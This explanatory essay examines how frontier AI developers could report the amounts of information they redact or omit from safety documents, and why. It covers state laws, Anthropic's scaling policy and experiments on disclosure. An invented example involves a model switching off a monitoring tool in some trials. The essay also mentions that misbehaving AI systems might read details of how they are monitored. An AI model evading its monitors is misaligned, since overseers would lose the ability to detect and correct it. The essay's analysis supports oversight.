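# Aggregate Reporting on Withheld Information by AI Developers

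## What does it mean to report on withheld information in aggregate?

Aggregate reporting means publishing totals of what an organisation has withheld, broken down by reason, without publishing the withheld content. Government agencies do this for records they refuse to release. If frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, did the same, they would publish how much they leave out of their safety documents and why.

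A company that reports on withheld information in aggregate tells outsiders that the information exists, how much of it there is and why the company is withholding it, without revealing the content. The practice responds to the old problem that outsiders can't judge whether a company is right to keep a secret without seeing it, but the information would no longer be secret if the company published it.

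Four kinds of document matter here. A safety framework sets out in advance how a developer will test its models for catastrophic risks and what precautions it will take if the tests find dangerous abilities. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish one. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and gives the results of tests on it. In a risk report, a developer publicly assesses the catastrophic risks its models pose and its safeguards against them. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer Anthropic, provides for one every three to six months. In an incident report, a developer informs an authority that something has gone wrong, for instance that it lost control of a model and someone was hurt. The public cannot use California's public records act to obtain the incident reports that developers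 file with the state, because *Senate Bill No. 53* exempts them.

Information can be missing from a published document because the developer redacted it or omitted it. A redaction is a visible removal, with a black bar or a note showing where text or data used to be. An omission leaves no gap because the developer never wrote the information into the published version. The ground for withholding something is the developer's stated reason, such as trade secrets or public safety. Omissions usually come with no stated ground, and a count of redactions does not include them.

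### Deep and shallow secrets

Legal scholars distinguish between shallow secrets, which people know are being kept from them, and deep secrets, which they don't. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) builds on this distinction, which the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, but not what the boss said there, faces a shallow secret and can ask about it. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and she doesn't know to ask.

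Pozen applies this to governments and concludes that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones. Freedom-of-information laws do little to expose deep secrets, because a requester has to describe the records she wants and cannot do so if she does not suspect they exist. One remedy he proposes is "second-order" disclosure, in which officials publish the types of action they have taken, their reasons and their legal authority, but withhold the details. Aggregate reporting by AI developers would be a form of second-order disclosure. Pozen's practical point that people cannot ask about secrets they do not suspect also applies to private companies, although his constitutional arguments do not. Scheppele's own examples were disputes between private parties. Pozen concedes that second-order disclosures may be too general for rigorous scrutiny, almost always come after the fact and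 allow no back-and-forth.

### Degrees of disclosure

There are several degrees of disclosure between a deep secret and full publication. An invented case makes them easier to compare. A developer called Larkfield writes a risk report of 100 pages and 800 paragraphs. Before publication, its staff remove 40 paragraphs: 24 as trade secrets, 8 for cybersecurity, 6 for public safety and 2 for privacy. One of the 24, on page 47, describes how the model switched off a monitoring tool in three of fifty trials. Larkfield's managers find this embarrassing, but it is not a trade secret. Another test, of whether the model would help someone make a toxin, went badly, and the drafters left it out of every version of the report.

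| Degree | What Larkfield publishes about the missing text |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing; the remaining paragraphs close up over the gaps |
| Notice | A sentence in the introduction: the public version leaves some text out |
| Count | 40 of 800 paragraphs withheld |
| Count by ground | Trade secrets 24, cybersecurity 8, public safety 6, privacy 2 |
| Itemised list | 40 entries, each with a page, a length, a ground and a line of explanation |
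| Outside review | The opinion of an independent reviewer who has read the full text |

If a developer withholds information without saying so, readers assume the report is complete. Something similar happens with safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' frameworks, found that a reader could not identify two-thirds of the material change from the developers' own accounts, and that this unidentifiable part tended to loosen the frameworks. The study covers revisions, not withheld test results, and makes no claim about intent.

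A notice turns a deep secret into a shallow one, because readers learn that something is missing. Larkfield's readers can now ask about the missing text, though they cannot tell whether it is a telephone number or a chapter. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a Frontier Risk Report published by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a note that some supporting context is missing and that the text does not mark each omission. A notice can also give general reasons for withholding text. The introduction to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives two reasons, that some passages would make misuse easier and that others are commercially sensitive, and lists who may read the full text.

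An aggregate count shows how much information a developer has withheld without revealing what it was. Larkfield's report omits one paragraph in twenty, and if the next edition omits one in eight, journalists and regulators can ask why. They can't tell from the count whether Larkfield is protecting the public or itself.

The count by ground partly achieves that, and the term "aggregate reporting" properly describes this level of disclosure. Readers learn that Larkfield attributes 60 per cent of its withholding to trade secrets and 15 per cent to public safety, and they can compare those shares with another developer's. The paragraph on page 47 stays confidential because the report counts it among 24 trade secrets without distinguishing it from the others.

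An itemised list of redactions might expose one that is poorly justified. If an entry reads "page 47, one paragraph, trade secret, result of a monitoring test", a specialist will wonder why a test result counts as a trade secret. (US courts can demand a similar index from agencies in disputes over public records.) But detailed entries can also reveal sensitive information. An entry for a short gap in the chapter on biological weapons, for example, shows a potential attacker where to look. Vague entries are safer but less informative. Anthropic commits to disclosing that each redaction in its risk reports exists, and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that in many cases the justification will be "very high-level" and its policy does not promise totals.

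Only someone who reads the full text can establish that page 47 holds no trade secret. METR did this for the Opus 4.6 report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists five redacted passages, four withheld as intellectual property and one for public safety. The reviewers considered the scope of the redactions, whether they agreed with the stated reasons, whether the redactions reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them bore on METR's disagreements with the report. The public receives only the reviewers' verdict and has to trust them. Anthropic had also privately told METR things that were not in the report, and METR did not review whether each omission was appropriate. A reviewer working on the same terms would catch Larkfield's paragraph on page 47 but could miss the toxin test.

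### Units, denominators and materiality

Any total depends on what the developer counts as one withheld item, which may be a passage, a page, a document, a request or a decision. Larkfield's 40 withheld paragraphs are short. They appear on 25 of the report's 100 pages and make up 1,200 of its 40,000 words. So Larkfield has withheld 25 per cent of its report by pages affected, 5 per cent by paragraphs and 3 per cent by words, and all three figures are true. For incident reports that the public never sees, the natural unit is the whole document.

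The denominator is the total against which the withheld items are measured, and it turns a count into a rate. Without it, even a very large count can be hard to interpret. US agencies reported 23,421,098 classification activities for fiscal year 2008, a record according to Pozen, but nobody could tell from that number alone whether officials had become more secretive or were producing more documents.

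Omissions are harder to count, because nobody can list everything a report might have contained. They can be counted only after someone specifies what the report must contain. If Larkfield had to state both how many safety tests it ran on the model and how many it reports, the two numbers would differ by one because of the omitted toxin test. Existing rules partly do this by specifying what reports must cover. Anthropic's policy, for example, calls for each risk report to document the capability and alignment evaluations of every model it covers (alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends), but it doesn't call for the report to state how many evaluations there were.

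Withheld information is material if it would change an informed reader's view of the risk. The total number of redactions doesn't show this, since thirty-nine of Larkfield's forty redactions could be immaterial and the other decisive. Under Anthropic's policy, which includes a version of this test, a report is "significantly redacted" if the missing information is something a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the overall risk, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company. Anthropic's own executives and governing bodies decide whether a report meets that description, although at least 200 employees receive the unredacted text and could object. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside evaluators who have seen the withheld material also explain whether any redactions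 affect their conclusions.

### Legitimate and abusive secrecy

Developers are right to withhold much of the information they keep private. A working method for bypassing a model's safeguards is useful mainly to people who want to bypass them, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could serve as instructions. Training methods are expensive to develop, and competitors would copy them. Reports may contain personal information about employees or users. Export controls and national security rules forbid some disclosures. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds a reason specific to AI, which is that misbehaving AI systems might gain access to the reported information. This is an argument against describing too exactly how a company monitors its models.

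A reason for withholding information from the public may not justify withholding it from a regulator. The same paper argues that confidentiality alone should not generally keep material safety information from a regulator with the relevant legal authority. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly suggests giving the public high-level summaries of sensitive internal governance details and giving the rest to regulators and trusted third parties.

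Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave a clear example of legitimate withholding in a joint statement on 5 December 2026. They announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. They also did not name the vulnerable algorithms in the statement. They said that the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer and rest on different mathematics, are unaffected, and urged everyone to move to them faster.

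The reason for withholding fits what was withheld, because publishing the method would help attackers against every system whose owner has not yet switched, and readers can act on the warning without it. Of the degrees above, this statement is a notice with reasons. It gives no count, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies found two weaknesses or twenty, but here a count would do little to help them decide what to do. They also have to trust the assurance that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

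Abusive secrecy is withholding that the stated ground does not justify. Larkfield's page 47 is an example, and so would be a public-safety redaction that removes a whole unflattering page because one sentence on it is dangerous. The definition depends on whether the ground fits the content because outsiders can seldom prove a motive, though they can easily imagine one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* observes that developers may be reluctant to disclose governance practices that reveal inadequate internal processes. It proposes letting third parties keep reviews of these practices confidential, which lowers the risk to a developer's reputation and may make the developer more willing to submit to scrutiny. An expert would then see the weak processes, but the public would not. Anthropic's policy does not list embarrassment as a ground for withholding,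 but the list is expressly open-ended.

### Where comparable reporting already exists

Risk reports from AI developers are too recent to show how years of publishing totals would affect secrecy. Older practices offer better evidence, each for a different reason. US agencies that refuse freedom-of-information requests must cite a legal exemption, and they publish yearly totals for each exemption, which is very nearly a count of withholdings by reason. Technology companies' reports on government demands for user data come from private firms, often under laws that stop them from describing individual demands. Counts of classified information concern national security, where outsiders are least able to check claims that disclosure would be dangerous.

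Regulators that receive safety data from companies check whether the companies' claims of commercial confidentiality are justified. These checks yield an overturn rate, which is the share of challenged or audited withholding decisions found to be unjustified. The rate is relevant to AI developers because their incentives resemble those of the companies. Outsiders, including METR, have reviewed AI developers' own redactions only a few times, but those reviews cover the documents to which aggregate reporting would apply.

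## What must AI developers already say about their redactions?

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI safety laws that regulate how developers redact the safety documents they have to publish. Anthropic has also adopted redaction rules for its own risk reports. A developer that follows these rules will usually tell readers that text is missing and why, but it doesn't have to tell them how much is missing.

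### California's redaction clause

*Senate Bill No. 53* covers redactions in subdivision (f) of its main section on transparency, which Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces in full. A developer may make redactions that are necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

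Developers may redact only on the listed grounds, which include neither embarrassment nor privacy. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, publishes its risk report to comply with the act. It withheld two paragraphs for privacy, and could defend those redactions only by citing a law that forbids it to publish the information. Withholding the paragraph on page 47, about the model that switched off a monitoring tool, would be harder to defend because the paragraph is not a trade secret. Larkfield's lawyers might cite cybersecurity instead. That could justify hiding how the model switched the tool off, but would hardly justify hiding that it did so in three of fifty trials.

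The act does not define "character", but the natural reading is that the developer should say what kind of information is missing, such as a training method or test results. The developer has to do this only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This qualifier keeps a description from revealing what the redaction protects, but the same concern can then justify both removing a passage and saying almost nothing about it. The developer makes the first judgement on both. The wording does not clearly rule out a developer arguing that even the existence of a redaction is too sensitive to mention.

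The clause also doesn't require a count. It refers to "the redaction" in the singular, which suggests a separate description for each one, but it doesn't forbid grouping them. Larkfield could attach a note to each of the 40 paragraphs it withheld, which would let a reader count them. Or it could write a single paragraph explaining that it has removed details of its training methods, security and dangerous capabilities on grounds the law allows, which wouldn't reveal the number. Larkfield could argue that either approach complies.

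The redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with that section of the act. These are the safety framework, which large developers must publish, and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. The clause may not cover a risk report that a company publishes voluntarily. The act also lets a developer put the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, but it is unclear whether the clause then applies to the whole card.

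Omissions are a bigger gap. A large developer's transparency report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If Larkfield ran its toxin test as part of such an assessment, leaving out the result could break the law. But a summary is selective, so Larkfield could reduce a bad result to half a sentence about "mixed performance" without redacting anything, and the duty to describe redactions would not apply.

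### Enforcement in California

The act bans some false statements, but a false reason for a redaction isn't obviously one of them. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. When Larkfield calls page 47 a trade secret, it makes a false statement about trade secrets, which the ban doesn't mention. Larkfield would be more likely to violate the ban if the surrounding text implied that the monitoring tool had worked throughout, because the published report would mislead readers about how Larkfield manages the risk.

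AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) has the full text of the act, which sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A document with unexplained redactions would presumably not be compliant. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also describe their redactions, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

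The Attorney General would first have to learn that a redaction was unjustified. The act requires the developer to keep the unredacted information for five years, but gives no official or auditor a routine right to inspect it. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, and because of the five-year rule it would probably still exist.

An employee is the most likely source of a tip-off. The act protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. They may report to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the act's transparency rules, which include the redaction clause. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response. A member of Larkfield's safety team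 who had read page 47 could use either route. An editor who noticed the same thing might not be protected, because the protection depends on the person's job.

The act requires some aggregate reporting, but the reporting is done by state bodies and isn't about redactions. From 1 January 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Both reports go to the legislature and the governor, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act does not require either body to say how much it left out. So California's legislators have accepted that totals can inform the public about confidential material, but they haven't applied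 this to what developers withhold. An employee's complaint about a redaction could appear in the Attorney General's totals, but the act does not require a separate category for such complaints.

### New York and Illinois

New York's version is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the same five grounds for redaction as California's and says that developers must describe the nature and justification of their redactions where possible. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the redaction clause in much the same terms and adds that developers must retain the unredacted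 information. Neither law firm mentions a duty to count redactions.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315. The version engrossed in the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's redaction clause almost word for word, including the qualifier and the five-year retention period. It also does not require a count of redactions. The signed act may differ in detail, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that it closely follows the California and New York laws. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

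Illinois differs most in requiring independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it is the first state to do so. Under the engrossed text, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published under the act. The developer may impose security measures, such as banning copying or requiring the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises.

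The auditor has to assess compliance with the whole section that contains the redaction clause. That clause permits only necessary redactions, so a conscientious auditor has to check whether each one was necessary. Larkfield's auditor would see page 47. The auditor might not see the toxin test, because it isn't in any version of the report, but could ask for test records if they were reasonably necessary to the audit.

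The public might learn little about the redactions. The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe material deviations, but doesn't have to give a separate opinion on redactions or state how many were unjustified. One unjustified redaction among forty might not count as a material deviation. The developer then publishes a high-level summary and a copy of the audit report, which it may redact. The state agency and the Attorney General also receive a redacted copy, and under the bill the access they can request is subject to redactions too. So the auditor may be the only outsider who has read the full text.

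The Illinois bill requires developers to provide their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. Researchers could count the redactions in those files by computer if developers marked them consistently, but the bill doesn't require them to.

These laws also apply to developers that have made no promises about redactions, as long as they meet the definitions. California and Illinois define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This endorsement doesn't commit OpenAI to do more than the laws require. But if the approach becomes a national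 standard, amending the shared clause to require a count of redactions could affect the whole industry.

### Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026, and it was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy lists four reasons for redacting a risk report:

- legal compliance, which includes export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties;
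- intellectual property, which includes technical details of models and training, trade secrets and "other confidential business information";
- public safety, for information that someone could exploit to cause harm;
- the privacy of individuals.

These reasons are broader than California's, even apart from Anthropic's list being open-ended. Confidential business information doesn't have to be a trade secret. For example, METR found no intellectual property in one passage that Anthropic had withheld on that ground, although the passage was commercially sensitive. The reference to contracts is also broad, because a company can create a contractual obligation by signing a confidentiality agreement. If Larkfield promised a supplier never to discuss a monitoring tool, it could cite "legal compliance" for withholding information about the tool's failures. California's clause mentions only federal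 and state law, so a contract alone would be a weaker excuse there.

Anthropic's promise is firmer in another respect, because its commitment to disclose that each redaction exists doesn't include California's qualifier. Version 3.4 introduced this requirement, though Anthropic says its previous risk report already met it. Readers of a report that follows the policy should therefore be able to count the redactions themselves, though they may not know how long each one is.

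The same version reduced the number of employees who see the full reports. Anthropic had previously promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and other regular-clearance staff receive a "minimally-redacted" version. The company explains that some information may be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. That reason is plausible, but the change means that most employees can no longer compare the public report with the full text. The promise to disclose each redaction applies to the public version, so the policy does not explicitly require Anthropic to tell the rest of its staff what their version leaves out. An employee who suspects a breach of the policy can report it anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on such reports.

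Anthropic must commission an external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and meets the policy's definition of "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (who oversees the policy), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body with a role in the company's governance) decides whether the report is significantly redacted. The policy joins these with "or", so the judgement of any one of them appears to be enough. The trust can also request a review of any risk report, though that review may be private.

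The first condition has recently become harder to interpret. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which includes doubling the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the rule on external review refers to highly capable models, and it isn't clear whether a company can cross the threshold before any of its models does.

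So far this ambiguity may have made little practical difference, because Anthropic has invited reviews anyway. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it is giving outside evaluators deep access and having them publish their evidence and conclusions. The evaluators' reports may also need redacting. For a review published in November, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed text, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

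When the policy's formal review does apply, reviewers receive the report with only the redactions Anthropic needs to comply with legal prohibitions or preserve its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They have to judge the redactions on the same four criteria METR considered for the Opus 4.6 report: scope, justification, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and materiality.

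The scope criterion comes closest to requiring a count, and a reviewer could easily satisfy it by giving one, but the policy doesn't require a number. The materiality criterion is narrower than it looks, because a redaction is material only if the reviewer disagrees with the report about something. Suppose a reviewer reads Larkfield's page 47, decides that three failures in fifty don't change the overall risk, and agrees with the report's conclusion. The redaction then isn't material, even though a member of the public might have reached a different conclusion from the same numbers. The definition of "significantly redacted" would cover this case better, because it concerns whether readers of the public version can form their own view.

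The four criteria don't cover omissions, but reviewers also have to say whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks it identifies. A reviewer who expected a toxin test and found none could point that out in that part of the review. This relies on the reviewer knowing what to expect, since the policy doesn't require Anthropic to list everything it left out.

Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and says that it addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as *Senate Bill No. 53* in separate compliance frameworks. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so whether Anthropic's promises on redactions are enforceable may depend on whether it has repeated them in those frameworks. The same mechanism could make aggregate reporting binding without a new law. If a large developer promised in its California framework to publish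 yearly totals of its redactions, and then failed to, the Attorney General could argue that it had broken the framework. The developer could still withdraw the promise by amending the framework, but if the change was material it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Periodic totals

California's act, the engrossed Illinois bill and Anthropic's policy do not require a periodic total of redactions, and the law firms' summaries of New York's clause don't mention one. An outsider could try to work out a total from published documents. For Anthropic's risk reports, this would mean counting the notices in each report and sorting them by reason. For documents published under the state laws, it would work only where the developer had described each redaction separately. Comparing two companies would be even harder, because they might count redactions in different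 units.

Recent legislative proposals focus on giving outsiders access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), suggests five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI-driven self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI as a whole. Reporting on redactions isn't one of the five, though a law on risk assessments could easily include it. A company could also start publishing totals on its own. Laws have followed company practice before. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that developers' safety frameworks served as a foundation for the California and New York laws and for the EU's AI Act.

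The table compares the existing rules. New York's column relies on the law firms' summaries, and Illinois's on the engrossed bill.

| Requirement | California | New York | Illinois | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of redactions | Yes, as far as the reason for redacting permits | Yes, where possible | Same as California | Yes, for each redaction in a public risk report |
| Ground | Yes, with the same qualifier | Yes, where possible | Same as California | A brief justification, as an aim |
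| Count in each document | No | None mentioned | No | No, but readers can count the notices |
| Total across documents | No | None mentioned | No | No |
| Report on omissions | No | None mentioned | No | No, but external reviewers assess whether the information is sufficient |
| Outside check | No routine check | No mandatory audit | Yearly audit from 2028, with access to unredacted versions | External review if a report covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted, or if the trust requests one |

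## How could counts and reasons deter unjustified secrecy?

Published totals would discourage unjustified secrecy only if they changed what a developer expects to gain or lose by it. A self-interested developer withholds information without good reason when

B > p × S + R

B is the benefit of keeping the information secret, p is the chance that someone shows the withholding to be unjustified, and S is the resulting sanction, including lost business as well as fines. R is the reputational harm the developer suffers even if nobody proves anything, because readers can see that it is hiding something and trust it less.

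Suppose Larkfield's managers expect to lose a $3 million contract if they publish page 47, which shows the model switching off a monitoring tool. They put p, the chance of being caught if they hide it, at 2 per cent. Being caught would cost them $21 million, including California's maximum fine of $1 million and $20 million in lost business. If readers don't know that anything is missing, R is zero. The expected cost of secrecy is then $420,000, so Larkfield hides the page. If p rose to 10 per cent and R to $1 million, the expected cost would be $3.1 million, slightly more than the contract is worth, and Larkfield would publish. The fine makes little difference, because even if Larkfield were certain to be fined, it would lose only a third of the contract's value.

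The condition describes calculated concealment better than habit. A lawyer may cut a passage because cutting is safer for her. B is small in that case, so a minor burden, such as having to explain the cut to a colleague, could change her mind. Counts and reasons should therefore reduce careless secrecy more easily than they reduce the concealment of a very damaging result.

### Four routes to deterrence

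Comparison with other developers can raise both p and R. If Larkfield withholds 5 per cent of its paragraphs and its three closest rivals withhold between 1 and 2 per cent, journalists will ask why, and an auditor may decide to start with Larkfield. The comparison makes it more likely that someone will look, although it doesn't identify page 47 as the problem. Larkfield also loses some trust in the meantime.

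Having to state a ground mainly raises S. Without that requirement, Larkfield could wait until somebody discovered the missing paragraph and then choose the best excuse. Once an employee has written "trade secret" beside it, the company is committed to that ground, and a false ground looks more like deliberate concealment than silence does. Some employees who would quietly leave a paragraph out will refuse to sign a false statement about it. How much S rises depends on the law, and California's act doesn't clearly punish a false ground.

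General reasons may achieve little unless the developer also says what they apply to. *Silent Revision*, the study of changes to safety frameworks, distinguishes a justification, which explains why a framework changed, from an enumeration, which lists what changed. It argues that outsiders can audit the changes only if they have the list. Developers that listed more items left a smaller share of their changes unidentified. Whether the account was a list or a narrative mattered less. The two formats differed by eight percentage points, which could be chance because the study compared only eight pairs of versions. By analogy, a paragraph of general reasons for redacting would deter unjustified secrecy less than a count of redactions for each reason.

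To publish a total, a developer has to keep a log of what it withholds, and the log can change behaviour before anyone outside sees a number. If each entry names the person who asked for the redaction and the person who approved it, more colleagues know about page 47, which raises p. A manager who wants to avoid embarrassment also has to persuade someone else to approve the entry, so secrecy is worth less to her. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) point out in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that a company's own environmental, safety or financial officers can use a disclosure requirement to win support for improvements they had already proposed without success. Larkfield's head of safety, for example, could tell her colleagues that the company is about to have the worst figures in the industry.

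The same paper reports that companies often act before the public does. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their releases came out. Fung and colleagues compare this anticipation to the deterrent effect of ordinary regulation. But some manufacturers later reduced their pollution only on paper, by changing their estimating techniques or definitions, and AI developers could lower their redaction counts the same way.

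Finally, a log preserves evidence for later investigators. Suppose the chance that someone discovers an unjustified redaction is 3 per cent a year while the evidence survives. If it survives for five years, the chance of discovery rises to about 14 per cent. California already requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years, but not a record of who decided to withhold it and why. Yearly totals would help investigators decide where to start, for example if trade-secret redactions doubled just before an important product launch. The deterrent is weaker for managers who expect to leave before an unjustified redaction is discovered.

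### When silence is bad news

Whether counts and reasons deter unjustified secrecy depends on what readers infer from missing information, and economic theory predicts that they will infer the worst. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers in his model expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

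Suppose developers test their models for safety and get scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), each equally likely. They can publish the score or say nothing, but they can't lie. If readers assume that a silent developer has an average score, 3, then developers with a 4 or a 5 will publish, because silence makes them look worse than they are. Only those with a 1, 2 or 3 are now silent. Readers who realise this will expect a silent developer to have a 2, so developers with a 3 publish as well. The average among the rest falls to 1.5, and developers with a 2 publish. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, so readers can infer their score. Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked for AI developers, unjustified secrecy would be pointless, because hiding a bad result would look as bad as publishing it.

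But unraveling needs several conditions:

- Readers can verify what the developer publishes.
- Readers know that the developer has the information. If it may never have run the test, silence is weaker evidence of a bad score.
- Publishing costs little. If it cost as much as one point on the scale, a developer with a 2 would be left with 1 after publishing, while readers would credit it with 1.5 if it stayed silent.
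- Readers and developers agree on which results are good, and readers work through the reasoning above.

Safety documents often fail to meet these conditions. A developer with an excellent score may still withhold the details of a test because they would help an attacker, so honest and dishonest developers alike have a reason not to publish. Outsiders also often don't know which tests a developer ran. Readers therefore can't interpret a gap in a risk report the way they would interpret silence in Milgrom's model.

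Developers are more likely to be drawn into publishing a count of their redactions than the redacted text, because a count reveals much less and everyone knows that a developer could produce one. If a few developers with low totals published them voluntarily, readers would have some reason to suspect that the others had higher totals. Developers with middling totals would then gain by publishing too. This could put pressure on developers even without a law, provided that somebody verified the figures and readers took silence as a sign of a high total.

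### Readers who are not sceptical enough

Experiments suggest that readers often don't assume the worst when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple game. One player, the sender, sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and decides whether to reveal it. The sender can't lie. The other player, the receiver, then guesses the number. The sender earns more if the guess is high, and the receiver earns more if it is accurate. In theory, receivers should treat silence as a 1. But senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, so they had good reason to expect to benefit from withholding low numbers.

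*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) built on this design. In its one-number version, senders revealed 57.2 per cent of all numbers but only 16.5 per cent of the 1s and 2s. If each number came up equally often, nearly four in five of the withheld numbers were 1s or 2s. Yet receivers who saw nothing guessed close to 3, the average of all the numbers, as if senders had withheld numbers at random.

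In the main version, each sender had two numbers and could reveal both, one or neither. Farina and Leccese expected receivers to become more suspicious when they saw one number and a gap in place of the other. The senders expected this too, and revealed twice as many of the bad numbers, 33.4 per cent. But the receivers' guesses and stated beliefs hardly changed, so the more visible gap deterred concealment because senders expected suspicion, not because receivers became much more suspicious.

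This is encouraging for aggregate reporting, at least at first. Larkfield's managers might publish page 47 because they expect journalists to criticise a high total, even if no journalist would have noticed it. The effect may not last, because developers will learn whether anyone reacts. Readers can also learn to be more sceptical when they discover what was withheld, but readers of a risk report rarely do. Jin and colleagues found the lack of scepticism when players did not get repeated feedback, and according to Farina and Leccese it tends to disappear when players find out what the senders had withheld.

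A published count could help such readers in two ways. First, it would show them that something is missing, which the players in these games always knew but readers of safety documents may not. Second, it would let them compare developers, which is easier than interpreting one gap by imagining what every kind of developer would have done in the same position. A reader could see from a table that Larkfield withholds three times as much as its rivals. An overturn rate would help even more, because it would give readers feedback they otherwise lack. If auditors had found a fifth of trade-secret redactions unjustified, a reader could apply that rate to the next report. However, the second experiment suggests that visibility alone may not make readers more sceptical.

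Developers seem to behave rather like the senders, whether or not they mean to. *Silent Revision* found that 70 per cent of changes that weakened a safety framework went unidentified in the developers' own accounts, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

Readers can also be too suspicious. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021), in *Classified or Coverup?*, gave people official documents about the crash of TWA Flight 800, which conspiracy theorists blame on an American missile. In the first study, with 2,524 participants, one group read the plain documents, another read the same text with black boxes that covered only blank space, and a third read recipes instead. On a scale from 1 to 6, average belief in the conspiracy was 2.32 with the plain documents, 2.52 with the black boxes and 2.60 with the recipes. The difference between the first two groups was 0.15 standard deviations.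 The black boxes therefore cancelled most of the documents' reassuring effect. The lack of a specific reason for the redactions does not appear to cause the black boxes' effect.

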